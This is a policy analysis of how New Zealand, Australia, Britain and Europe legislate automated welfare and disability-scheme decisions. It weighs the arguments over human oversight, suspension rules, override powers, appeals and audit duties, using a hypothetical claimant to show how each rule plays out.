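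The ministry's treatment of teenagers shows that lawmakers choose what happens when a parent doesn't reply. A parent's benefit can include a dependent child past the age of 18 if the child is still in education. Under the old process, if the parent didn't answer the ministry's letter, the program kept treating the child as dependent until the end of that year. Under the February 2025 proposal, the program would instead remove the child at 18. The two rules are equally easy to automate, but the old one risks overpaying some families, while the new one risks cutting off families who qualify.

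RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the Law Society had raised a related problem with benefit sanctions, some of which depend on judgements about how people manage money or do community work. The ministry responded to such concerns by telling RNZ (2025) that it didn't automate sanctions and had no plans to. That is the right policy, but the law doesn't require it.

Neither impact statement considered having the computer run the reviews while an official checked each case where the recipient hadn't replied before payments stopped. For the yearly reviews, the ministry compared full automation with having staff process every review. It rejected the second option because it couldn't employ enough people, but didn't say how many it would need. Its quality assurance panel, which included ministry staff, noted that the argument made in January would have been stronger with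 that number.

The missing option might not need many staff. If 5% of the 332,000 failed to reply, and an official spent an hour trying to reach each person, the work would take 16,600 hours a year, or about 11 full-time staff. The 5% is a guess, and the true rate could be several times higher. Even at 20%, the ministry would need about 44 people, far fewer than the 150 it said it had avoided hiring for child support.

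## The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics of automated government would call human checks the wrong remedy even if New Zealand's ministry hired 44 officials to look into every unanswered review letter before it stopped a payment. They think people are bad at catching a computer's mistakes, and that promising a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a program it shouldn't use at all.

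Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and sorted them by how they try to keep a person involved.

### What the 41 policies require

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer. The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. An agency can escape such a rule by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends. The rule would cover Dana if a program stopped her payment by itself, but it might not if an official clicked "confirm" on a list of 200 names that included hers.

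Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without telling anyone what the human does. They named the practice by analogy with greenwashing. However, in AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng points to recent cases in which European courts took a more critical view of nominal human involvement. In one, drivers won an appeal against Uber and Ola over algorithms that managed, fined and fired workers. By Ng's account, nobody had yet used Article 22 successfully in Britain, so the size of the loophole depends on where the claimant lives.

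Another 14 policies emphasise discretion, meaning an official must be free to depart from the computer's result. This freedom helps claimants only if officials can tell which results to change. Officials may also use it unfairly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research on judges in Kentucky, who were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black.

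The other seven policies require "meaningful" human input. They come closest to what claimants need, but Green objects that their writers had little evidence that reviewers could provide such input. Programs often explain their results to help reviewers, but Green (2025) argues in *Using AI to Reform Government is Much Harder Than it Looks* that explanations make people trust the program more, even when it is wrong. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola is less pessimistic. His *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis which found that explanations can help if reading them is easier than doing the task unaided and the official has a good reason to look closely.

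Green's second complaint is that these policies excuse bad systems. An agency that has appointed a reviewer can adopt a program with known faults, because the reviewer is supposed to catch them. When the reviewer misses a fault, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the person who approved the result. If an understaffed agency wrongly suspended Dana, the official who had a few minutes to look at her file would appear to be at fault, while the managers who chose the program and set the workload would be less visible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, accepts that reviewers can become scapegoats and that their presence can create an "illusion of control".

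This argument applies less well to welfare because much of the evidence concerns programs that give an official a prediction, whereas most automated welfare decisions come from rules-based systems. An official with Dana's payslips and the act can redo her income calculation and find the doubled wages, which isn't possible with a prediction. Green's complaint about blame applies to both kinds of program, though, and a reviewer who must apply an unlawful rule will only repeat the program's answer.

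Whether a bigger budget would improve oversight depends on why reviewers miss errors. It would fix much of the problem if they are rushed, but if they defer to computers, it would just pay for more people to sign off on the computers' decisions. Green says that "[o]ftentimes the human overseers are on a tight schedule" (Financial Times, quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). He believes they also defer to computers, so he wants the agency to produce evidence before it hires anyone.

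### Justify the system first

Under his alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency can't adopt the system without democratic approval.

Suppose Dana's benefits agency wants a program that proposes suspending anyone who seems to have undeclared work, with an official confirming each suspension. The agency would first have to show that the program suits the decision. In his 2025 article, Green asks for concrete evidence that a tool is reliable for its purpose, that staff find it useful and that it improves their decisions. He describes social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who often ignored a program meant to help them decide which families to investigate. They wanted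 to know whether a child was in danger now, but the program predicted the child's safety over two years. Some of Green's other examples are dated, such as his doubts about AI that writes software, but a more capable model would not fix a program designed to predict the wrong thing.

The agency would then test its reviewers. It could give ordinary officials, working under ordinary time limits, 500 proposed suspensions, of which careful investigation had shown 50 to be wrong. If the officials caught 15 of the 50 but also cancelled 18 of the 450 correct suspensions, the number of wrong results would rise from 50 to 53, so by a simple count the review would have made things worse. But 15 people would keep money they were owed, while 18 payments that should have stopped would continue. A finance ministry and a claimants' group could reasonably disagree about whether that is a success. The test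 can't show how much a wrongly stopped payment matters, which is a good reason for Green's second stage.

A test like this takes much less work than the checking itself. If the officials spend 20 minutes on each case, and investigators spend two hours establishing each correct answer, the test takes about 1,170 hours, less than one person's working year. The invented agency's checks needed 22 people every year. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, the underlying difficulty is that another automated output costs very little, but a disputed one may need individual attention.

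The test would still be easy to get wrong. Spatola reports that people who have come to rely on an AI tool can miss even obvious errors, so a trial in the first week could overstate how well reviewers catch them. He recommends testing reviewers after repeated exposure and monitoring them once the system is running. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that it is hard to turn a legal requirement for effective oversight into measurable criteria. A legislature that adopted Green's proposal would have to say how many errors reviewers must catch, or let the agency set its own pass mark.

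### When the system works as intended

Green's first stage would stop many programs that don't work, but a program can also do exactly what the government wanted and leave people poorer. Philip Alston, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, made this case to the United Nations in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019). He wrote that governments had often digitised welfare while cutting its budget, restricting who could claim, and imposing tougher conditions and sanctions. The announcement of his report, carried by Scoop (2019), said more bluntly that the real motives were all too often "to slash welfare spending", set up intrusive surveillance and generate private profits.

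He also criticised how governments made these choices. They often had no sophisticated analysis of costs and benefits, and the analyses they did have covered financial effects but left out dignity, choice and privacy. Some ministers adopted digital systems without consulting anyone, and some officials treated the change as a purely administrative matter. India first ran Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, without a legal framework, and so without the debate a bill would have brought.

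The stronger argument against reviewers, which is an inference from this report, is that adding more of them can bring decisions into line with the law but can't make the law more generous. Suppose the government lowers the amount Dana can earn before her benefit falls, and the program applies the new limit correctly to her and 4,000 others. Reviewers could open every file and find no mistakes, yet everyone would still lose money.

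Automation isn't to blame for a cut that officials could apply with paper files, such as a lower income limit. Other measures, such as New Zealand's yearly reviews, are practical only with automation, though automation also helped the country pass child support on to poor families. Alston accepts that technology could improve welfare, and wants governments to start from claimants' living standards instead of from savings. His argument is therefore strongest where a government built the system to save money. If an impact statement includes promised savings from stopped payments, that is useful evidence of this aim.

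Even in a harsh or faulty system, staff can reduce the harm. After the Canadian province of Ontario automated its social assistance decisions in 2014, caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get fair results for claimants. Part of the reason, according to a Human Rights Watch submission to Alston, was that the software didn't let them challenge its finding that two people who had shared a home depended on each other financially. With an override, they would have had less need for subterfuge. Alston regrets the loss of human contact in digital services, and his report doesn't call for fewer staff.

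### Permission for one system at a time, and bans

A broad authorising provision like Australia's section 6A lets an agency add new programs without returning to parliament. Green's approach would instead require separate permission for each system, granted only after the public had seen the evidence and the system had been approved. New Zealand's ministry feared that a statutory list would cause delay. To avoid this, a legislature could let ministers approve systems through regulations that parliament can veto.

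Green also argues that governments should ban some uses outright. The case for a ban is strongest where no check could make the use acceptable. From a fraud score of 70 out of 100, a reviewer can learn how often the program's predictions come true for people with similar records, but not whether Dana committed fraud. A law could forbid an agency to refuse, cut or stop a payment because of a score. Courts sometimes reach a similar result without such a law. In Poland, judges ruled in 2018 against a scheme that sorted unemployed people to decide how much help they got.

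Decisions that depend on judgement are another candidate for a ban on automation. Alston reports that a jobseeker in Australia who misses a required activity can lose payments automatically, and that critics told him the system took no account of real life. A ban would require an official to consider why the person missed the activity. Chaney's bill and New Zealand's policy on sanctions both partly meet this aim.

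A wider ban on all risk scores would rule out some that help. In a randomised trial, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) found that giving child protection workers an algorithm's advice cut child injury admissions by 21%, and calculated that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. That result also counts against Green's claim that people can't use such tools well, although choosing which families to investigate is a different job from checking benefit decisions.

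A ban on automated decisions also leaves the work to officials, and New Zealand's accuracy figures show how often they make mistakes. Legislators can limit this problem by banning only automated decisions that take money away, so a program could still renew Dana's benefit in seconds.

### Who would judge the evidence

Green's proposal moves much of the work to an earlier stage, but somebody still has to do it. The agency needs people who can test a program and its reviewers, and the public needs someone outside the agency who can tell whether the tests were fair. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, testified to the US Senate that legislators could constrain agencies heavily and still get the outcomes they feared, and argued that results depend on whether government has enough competent people (Pahlka, 2024). Green doesn't dispute this, since he wants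 governments to get better at assessing AI. Without money to hire such people, the written justification could become another form in which the agency assesses itself.

Other safeguards already show that danger. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) criticises pre-launch assessments, public registers and wider audit powers when governments use them in isolation, and describes oversight without accountable human judgement as "simulation". *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) warns more broadly of "decoys" that create an illusion of accountability. A public hearing on a benefits program could become a decoy if the agency had already signed the contract.

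Public approval is also a weak protection for claimants, because voters who wouldn't tolerate automatic suspension of their own income might approve it for Dana's. Alston observes in his report that governments impose conditions on welfare claimants that better-off people would never accept. Green's second stage would force the government to defend such a system openly, but claimants could still lose the argument. They would still need rights that a majority can't remove in one consultation.

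The most urgent reply concerns programs already running, because testing them all would take years. If agencies dismissed their reviewers in the meantime, claimants would have neither Green's safeguards nor the existing ones. Green says governments shouldn't simply abandon human oversight, but a finance ministry looking for savings could quote his doubts about reviewers and ignore the rest of his proposal. *Discretion in the Loop* adds that people find it harder to contest the results of an opaque algorithm when no human is involved.

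An agency needs to keep people who can do the work it automates, as Sweden's experience shows. At the end of 2018, the Swedish employment service found that 10–15% of its automated checks on jobseekers' activity reports were wrong. These errors may have led it to wrongly withhold up to 70,000 payments. According to Human Rights Watch, the service went back to screening every report by hand until it could repair the system.

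## What the laws of Australia and New Zealand provide

Green proposes that a legislature see the evidence for each program before an agency can use it. In 2026 New Zealand and Australia both passed laws that let agencies automate decisions before anyone has designed all the programs that will make those decisions. New Zealand's law covers nearly every payment that the Ministry of Social Development handles. Australia's covers part of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for personal care, equipment and other support. The scheme had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Australia also uses an older tool to help decide how much home care the government funds for an elderly person. In November a Senate committee asked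 for legal changes so that health professionals could override it.

### How the two bills passed

The New Zealand government took the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill through Parliament under urgency at the end of May. This procedure skips the select committee, where the public can comment on a bill, as the RNZ journalist Lauren Crimp explained in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. The Human Rights Commission warned that skipping this stage removed a critical chance to test whether the safeguards protect people's rights, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026). The bill received assent on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), and most of it took effect on 1 July.

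Other agencies had raised doubts in private. The Ministry of Social Development (2026) reported in its disclosure statement for the bill that the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the new safeguards but "remains concerned" about the general power to automate. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises departments on drafting, had raised the risks of such a broad power at a meeting with the ministry in October 2025. The ministry then strengthened the bill's oversight provisions but kept the general power, arguing that on balance the safeguards reduced the risk. The ministry's own quality panel rated the updated impact statement only "partially meets" because the ministry had consulted so few people.

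In the disclosure statement, the ministry answered no when asked whether the bill creates or changes a power to make decisions with a significant effect on people's rights. That answer is hard to accept, because the ministry explains elsewhere in the statement that programs will suspend the benefits of people who don't reply, and that these people may lose income as a result. The ministry may have meant that automation changes only who exercises a power, but the bill also created a new duty to suspend sick people's benefits when a medical certificate is late.

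Louise Upston, the minister, said "the legislation has not kept up with how services are delivered today" (the New Zealand National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency*). The old law allowed automation only in listed areas.

Australia's bill took three months and attracted far more attention. The government introduced it on 14 May, mainly to slow the growth of spending on the scheme, and a Senate committee had received more than 4,000 submissions by early June. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

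That scrutiny changed little about automation. On 1 July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish certain automated arrangements seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The department's summary of the Senate amendments of 18 August, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation. The provisions that became law should therefore match those in the department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which includes the House's change. If so, the law keeps the most disputed provision, which allows a computer to make decisions that involve discretion or judgement.

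The Australian government's main reason is volume. The scheme processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and the department says officials couldn't handle them all by hand. This is plausible, since at one minute each the claims would occupy about 1,400 officials working eight-hour days. Computers already supported a large share of this work, so the act partly gives a legal basis to an existing practice.

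### Which decisions a computer may make

New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* lets the ministry automate nearly all welfare decisions. The ministry can approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under a "specified provision". The bill removes the old restriction to four kinds of matter and defines a specified provision as any provision of any legislation the ministry administers, including the law on state pensions and part of the law on veterans' support. The power also covers welfare programmes that have no basis in legislation.

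The bill's explanatory note says that the ministry may do this "with appropriate safeguards". News reports quoted the phrase as if it were part of the power, but the note's clause-by-clause account of section 363A(1), which grants the power, omits it. The legal safeguards are those in the rest of the section.

The new definition does not exclude decisions that need judgement. The ministry's Automated Decision-Making Standard, printed in full in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), clearly provides for some of these to be automated. Before automating a discretionary decision, staff must identify the legal risks and then remove them, reduce them or have the Business Owner accept them. The Standard's definition of automation also includes machine learning that no person has reviewed.

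The ministry's stated plans are much narrower than its powers. 1News reported in *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) that the ministry had again ruled out generative AI. Work and Income tells claimants in *Modernising our processes* (2026) that the ministry will automate more "rules-based processes". A later chief executive could change those plans without going back to Parliament.

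A second New Zealand Gazette notice, dated 1 July, approved a program for yearly reviews of the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit, which go to people raising children whose parents have died or can't look after them. The program follows the same steps as the ministry's other yearly reviews. The notice cites section 363A(3), the list that the bill repeals, as its legal basis, which is probably a mistake.

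Australia's act lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs under four provisions. One concerns the grouping of supports in a person's plan, and the other three concern claims and payments. The minister can add provisions by an instrument that either house of parliament can veto. The department is considering adding checks of applicants' age and residency. It left out the new method for calculating support budgets, due from April 2027, because nobody had yet settled how computers would be used in it. Chaney's complaint that a tribunal can only send a case back to the same tool is about disability support decisions, so it will matter a great deal whether the minister adds the planning provisions.

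For decisions under the listed provisions, a program may exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind". For example, a claim is payable only if the chief executive is satisfied that it meets certain requirements. A program can't be satisfied of anything, so the act has the chief executive write a "standard operating procedure instrument", a set of rules that lists particular circumstances and the decision that must always follow from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that a computer can detect those circumstances. An official decides any other case. In the department's example, a program approves a piece of equipment if its price is below a set limit, it is on an approved list and it fits the person's plan.

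Clare Brennan and two colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney said that, as far as they knew, the disability act's explicit permission to automate discretion was unprecedented in Australian law (Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*). They would allow it only where the discretion clearly benefits the person affected. They have a point about the wording, but section 6A of the social security law has covered any decision of the Secretary's since 2001, without excluding discretionary ones or requiring anyone to publish the rules. The disability act is more careful than that provision.

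Rules that look objective but leave something out are more likely to cause trouble. As introduced, the bill cut the time for making a claim from two years to 90 days and allowed late claims only in exceptional circumstances. The department lists the time limit among the things a computer can check objectively. Suppose a participant, Tom, sends in a claim on day 100 because he has spent a month in intensive care. A computer can tell that the claim is late, but whether a month in intensive care is exceptional is a judgement, so an official should make the decision. An official will do so only if the claim form asks Tom for a reason and the rules send claims with a reason to a person.

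The House's amendment could help here. It requires the chief executive to publish the proposed rules a week before making them, so a disability organisation might notice that they don't mention claims that are late for a good reason. A week is short, and the department's account includes no duty to respond to comments. Parliament can veto the minister's additions to the list of provisions, but not the rules themselves.

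### Whether anyone looks first

New Zealand suspends benefits before any human check, both in its yearly benefit reviews and, since 30 November, in its new medical reviews. People on a health-related benefit must send the ministry new medical evidence when the old certificate runs out. The ministry has to warn them at least 20 working days ahead, or as early as practicable. If the evidence doesn't arrive by the deadline, the ministry must suspend that benefit and, for the main benefits, most other payments the person receives. After eight weeks it must cancel them. The ministry plans to have a program carry out the suspensions.

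A claimant who contacts the ministry before the deadline with a good reason can get up to 40 more working days. After the deadline, the bill allows that extension only for people it classes as hospital or residential care beneficiaries. This is harsh on people who receive the benefit because they are ill. For example, a person with severe depression may have stopped opening letters, and the same illness keeps her from asking for more time.

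The bill provides for a check before some reviews take effect, but its purpose is to prevent overpayment. If a claimant has reported no change in income or certain costs for three years, or receives only top-up payments and declares no income, the ministry must consider asking for more information before it continues to pay. The ministry has no similar duty before it stops a payment.

Even this check isn't guaranteed to involve a person. The explanatory note says that "MSD staff" will have to consider the matter, but the clauses say "MSD must consider", meaning the ministry. Since the general power lets a system "comply with any obligation", the ministry could argue that a program may consider the matter instead. A court might not accept that, and the disclosure statement says that staff will do it. But the disclosure statement only accompanied the bill and doesn't bind the ministry as a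 clause would.

Under Australia's disability act, claims outside the published rules go to an official, but a program can decide claims within them, even when it refuses them. The department expects programs to reject claims that would exceed a person's budget, arrive late or come in the wrong form. The act also allows a program to recommend a result and leave the decision to an official. The department calls this an appropriate check, but the act doesn't require it for refusals.

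The same act gives people who don't reply much more time and more chances to respond than New Zealand's law does. The agency may suspend a participant's plan if she doesn't respond to reasonable attempts to contact her, and the House spelled out what reasonable means. The agency must make at least five attempts to contact her, her nominee or another authorised person directly, by the means the participant prefers, with three to four months between the first and the last. Attempts don't count while the person is in hospital or an institution, or is homeless. New Zealand requires only one notice, about four weeks ahead.

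If Dana missed a message because she was moving between friends' sofas, the attempts to reach her wouldn't count under the Australian rule, as long as the agency knew she was homeless. Under the New Zealand rule, she would lose her payment on the due date. During the extra months the Australian rule allows, the agency may go on funding people who no longer need it. The rule also isn't tied to automation, and the power to suspend plans isn't among the four provisions that programs may apply. But it shows that a legislature can write into law a usable test for when a person's silence counts, instead of relying on a date.

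The Senate added a similar protection for debts, which matters in Australia because of Robodebt. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing doesn't say that a person must read the response.

Australia's health department introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024 to assess older people for funded care. Trained assessors use the tool, but Brennan and colleagues, citing evidence given in parliament, write that they have to accept the outcome it generates. For example, the tool might place an 84-year-old who lives alone at a level that pays for a few hours of help a week. An assessor who has watched her try to get out of a chair might think she will fall without daily visits. The assessor can record what she saw, but the tool's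 result stands. Under the definition used here, the decision is automated even though an assessor is present.

The usual reason for binding officials in this way is consistency. But a rule that lets assessors depart from the tool if they write down why would give the government much of that consistency. It would also show the government where the tool goes wrong, because many of the reasons would concern the same kinds of case.

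### Who can replace a wrong result

For the disability scheme, the statute provides one person to check the computer's decisions, the chief executive. The chief executive "may" replace a computer's action if satisfied that it is "not correct or preferable", and can do so without the participant applying for a review. The new decision can be backdated to the day of the computer's, which would put the participant in the position she should have been in from the start.

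The chief executive can't delegate the power to correct automated decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says this keeps responsibility with the chief executive, and notes that the automation powers are the only ones the chief executive is expressly barred from delegating. But if the programs got one in a thousand of the 660,000 daily claims wrong, correcting the 660 errors at a minute each would take 11 hours. In practice, staff would have to prepare corrections in batches for the chief executive to approve, much as officials elsewhere approve a computer's recommendations.

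The ban makes sense for one of the powers it covers. Deciding to hand a class of decisions to a computer is rare and has large effects, so a single senior person should answer for it. Correcting a wrong claim is small, frequent work that many officials could do. Brennan and colleagues asked parliament to delete the ban and let officers substitute decisions, and their case seems strong. The government's revised memorandum still contains the ban.

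The act also doesn't oblige the chief executive to look for wrong results or to consider replacing a result when a participant asks. The drafting office's 2025 guidance had told drafters to think about such a duty. The department tells participants to use the agency's ordinary complaints process if they believe the data or the program was at fault.

New Zealand's bill does not give the ministry's officials their own power to override a computer's decision. The power to correct one comes from the Standard and the existing law on reviews, and a claimant has to start the process. This is better than Australia's arrangement because the Standard requires the reviewer to look beyond the automated step, but worse because the ministry can revise the Standard.

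In aged care, the Senate committee called, with support from across the political spectrum, for immediate legal changes to let health professionals override the assessment algorithms in Support at Home, the home care program, according to a summary of an ABC report (Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*). This request suggests that a new instruction from the department would not be enough to let assessors override the algorithms. The committee was also worried about a newer mechanism for prioritizing people with complex needs, which critics said left too little flexibility in assessments. Officials said they were already reviewing it to make sure that it protects vulnerable people.

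### Appeals and audits

Both new laws leave existing appeals in place. A New Zealand claimant can go to a benefits review committee, then to an appeal authority outside the ministry, and then to the courts. Some medical questions go to a medical board. Section 310V of the bill refers claimants to these rights "by way of explanation only", since they come from another part of the Social Security Act.

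The rights may now be less useful to people whose payments stop because they didn't reply. When the ministry could choose whether to stop a payment, a claimant could argue that it should have decided differently. The bill removes no right of appeal, but it requires the ministry to suspend a medical benefit if the evidence is late. An appeal authority that found the evidence was late would have little left to decide beyond whether the ministry gave proper notice and dealt properly with any request for more time.

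In Australia, the act treats a program's action as the chief executive's own, so participants keep the review rights they would have against a human decision. But the law normally stops officials from reviewing decisions they took part in, and the chief executive now legally makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a day. The act therefore allows the chief executive to review these decisions personally, which is reasonable because no person made them.

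The act doesn't create a right of review for actions that didn't already carry one. The participant can complain, and the chief executive may substitute a better result. Brennan and colleagues wanted the act to guarantee an outside appeal on the merits for every decision that a computer made or strongly influenced, if the same decision made by a person would have been open to review. They also asked the agency to set up accessible ways to seek an internal review.

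The aged care tool had drawn 834 requests for review by March 2026, according to evidence cited by Brennan and colleagues. Without the total number of assessments, or the share of requests that succeeded, the figure can't show how often the tool is wrong. They also cite a 50% rise in demand for advocates' help since the tool was introduced. Some of that rise probably has other causes, because the government introduced sweeping aged care reforms in late 2025 and older people had new co-payments to ask about.

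None of the laws behind these systems provides for a standing independent auditor. New Zealand's ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner, and now also the Human Rights Commission, about the wording of the Standard. Neither has to approve it, and the ministry doesn't have to consult them about individual programs. The Standard requires a review of each program's compliance at least once every three years but doesn't specify who must do it, so the ministry can review itself. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating the aged care tool but opened that inquiry after the tool was in use.

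In the disability scheme, the chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do. The department suggests testing, legal checks and audits, and says that the agency is adding automation to its internal audit program. The annual report must describe the kinds of computer action that the chief executive found wrong, but it need not include the number of wrong actions, so a reader couldn't tell whether a fault had affected three participants or 30,000.

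The act requires one review of the changes, in 2029, by someone with no connection to the agency or the department. The report will go to parliament. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing lists the review's subjects, which include access to the scheme and rights of review and appeal. Automation isn't on the list, although a determined reviewer could examine it under appeals.

### What an agency can change by itself

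The two countries have written similar safeguards into different kinds of document, which decides who can weaken them later.

| Safeguard | New Zealand | Australia's disability scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that a computer decided | Standard | Act, if the law already required a notice |
| Publishing how the program decides | Standard | Act, for rules that replace judgement |
| A person hearing a challenge | Standard | Existing review process, which programs can't yet run |
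| Replacing a wrong result | Standard, after a challenge | Act, by the chief executive alone |
| Appeal outside the agency | Act | Act, if the decision already carried one |
| Checking the whole system | Standard | Act sets a general duty, and the agency chooses most of the checks |

New Zealand's bill brings the Standard closer to the statute by requiring it to contain provisions that "address" seven topics, including accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight. These topics match, in the same order, seven headings in the version the ministry issued on 7 May, three weeks before the bill reached Parliament. Parliament made the headings compulsory and left the text under them to the ministry.

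The ministry can no longer drop human oversight from the Standard, and it has to show any change to two outside bodies first. But it could replace the rule that a person must hear every challenge with a promise to involve people "where appropriate", and the Standard would still address human oversight. Parliament could have prevented that by adding a sentence requiring that a person with the power to correct the decision hear any challenge. The ministry already followed that rule, so writing it into the law would have cost nothing extra.

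Australia put more into the act but limited what happens if the agency ignores it. Under the act, a computer's decisions aren't invalid just because the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful results, or because someone wasn't told that a computer made the decision. The department argues that any doubt about thousands of decisions a day could disrupt the payments that participants rely on. It adds that people can still go to court, and that a decision that breaks some other rule may still be invalid.

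The argument is good for approvals, because a participant whose claim a program has paid would gain nothing if a court declared the payment void over a skipped test. It is much weaker for refusals, because a participant whose claim a program has wrongly rejected would want the rejection overturned. Parliament could have kept payments valid whatever the agency's failings, and let participants overturn refusals made by a program the agency had not tested. As the law stands, the duty to test relies on the chief executive's diligence and on any steps the minister chooses to specify, since the act doesn't oblige the minister to specify any.

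None of the automation provisions in either law mentions staff or money for checking. New Zealand's Standard comes closest, by requiring agreement on how to resource monitoring before a program starts. Brennan and colleagues asked the Australian agency to train its staff to review automated decisions and to consult them before adopting systems they will have to use, but the automation provisions require neither.

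## What the laws of Britain and Europe provide

Brennan and colleagues ask for trained reviewers, and European Union law will soon partly require them. From December 2027, benefits agencies in the EU that use certain AI systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. Finland already prohibits automating decisions that need individual judgement, and France requires a person to decide when someone asks an agency to reconsider an automated decision. Britain loosened its general rules on automated decisions in February 2026, but a separate British law provides for an independent reviewer who reports every year. These laws suggest that legislatures do consider human checks when they automate welfare decisions, but they do much less to ensure that agencies have enough people to carry out those checks.

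### Britain's rules for decisions made by computer alone

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make British benefit decisions, so the conditions on automation come mainly from data protection law. The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after leaving. Until February 2026, its Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A law could authorise such decisions only if it also laid down "suitable measures" to protect people's rights, according to the text in Fieldfisher's *Article 22*.

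The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced this rule with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An agency no longer needs an exception for most automated decisions, but under the safeguards in Article 22C it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The agency has to supply the people who intervene, but the article doesn't specify how many it needs or how quickly they must respond.

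All four safeguards can come after the decision has taken effect. If Dana lived in Britain and a program stopped her payment because she missed a message, she could ask for a person to intervene, but nobody would have to look at her case before the payment stopped. Article 22C also doesn't require that the person who intervenes be able to replace the decision. Benefit law partly fills that gap by letting claimants ask the benefits department to reconsider a decision about their entitlement and then appeal to a tribunal.

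Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, which matters to anyone claiming because of illness or disability. An agency can fully automate these decisions only if the person explicitly consents, or if a law or contract provides a basis and the processing serves a substantial public interest. Section 2 looks like a law of this kind, so the department could probably automate some decisions based on medical certificates if it could show the public interest. *Part 5 (Data Protection)*, an unsigned briefing on the bill, objected that people would lose their existing protection for all other data.

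### Decisions that an official signs

Article 22C applies only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". If an official takes a meaningful part, the agency owes none of the four safeguards, even when a program's recommendation strongly influenced the result, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*.

A signature alone isn't enough, so Dana could argue that an official who confirmed 200 suspensions in ten minutes was not meaningfully involved in hers. But she would first have to find out how quickly the official worked, and the agency itself decides whether its decisions are "solely automated" unless someone challenges it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, notes that human review both determines whether a decision is solely automated and serves as a safeguard. This gives agencies an incentive to add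 a modest check before a decision, because doing so can free them from having to offer human review afterwards.

The act gives one clue to what "meaningful" means. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The minister can also make regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve, to settle whether particular kinds of case meet the test. A good regulation might require the official to have opened the claimant's file and had time to read it, while a bad one could accept the approval of 200 cases in a single batch.

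Huq thinks an older rule of public law could cover some of the decisions that Article 22C misses. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer the legal question. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore ask whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case. Before confirming Dana's suspension, the official would need some idea of how often the program was wrong.

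That duty would be useful but hard to enforce, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were sufficient. Huq's extension of the rule to AI is also an argument about what the law should require, and Dana would need to bring a judicial review to test it.

Departmental promises have not lasted as well as either rule. In 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits department, removed references to "meaningful input from staff" and to claimants' options for review or appeal from its personal data guidance, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’* (2023). The new text allowed fully automated decisions where the law permits them. Claimants kept their statutory appeal rights, but anyone who relied on the guidance for a human check lost that check without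 a vote in Parliament. In February 2026 a minister confirmed that DWP automates decisions in some areas and said it tells customers when it may have done so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

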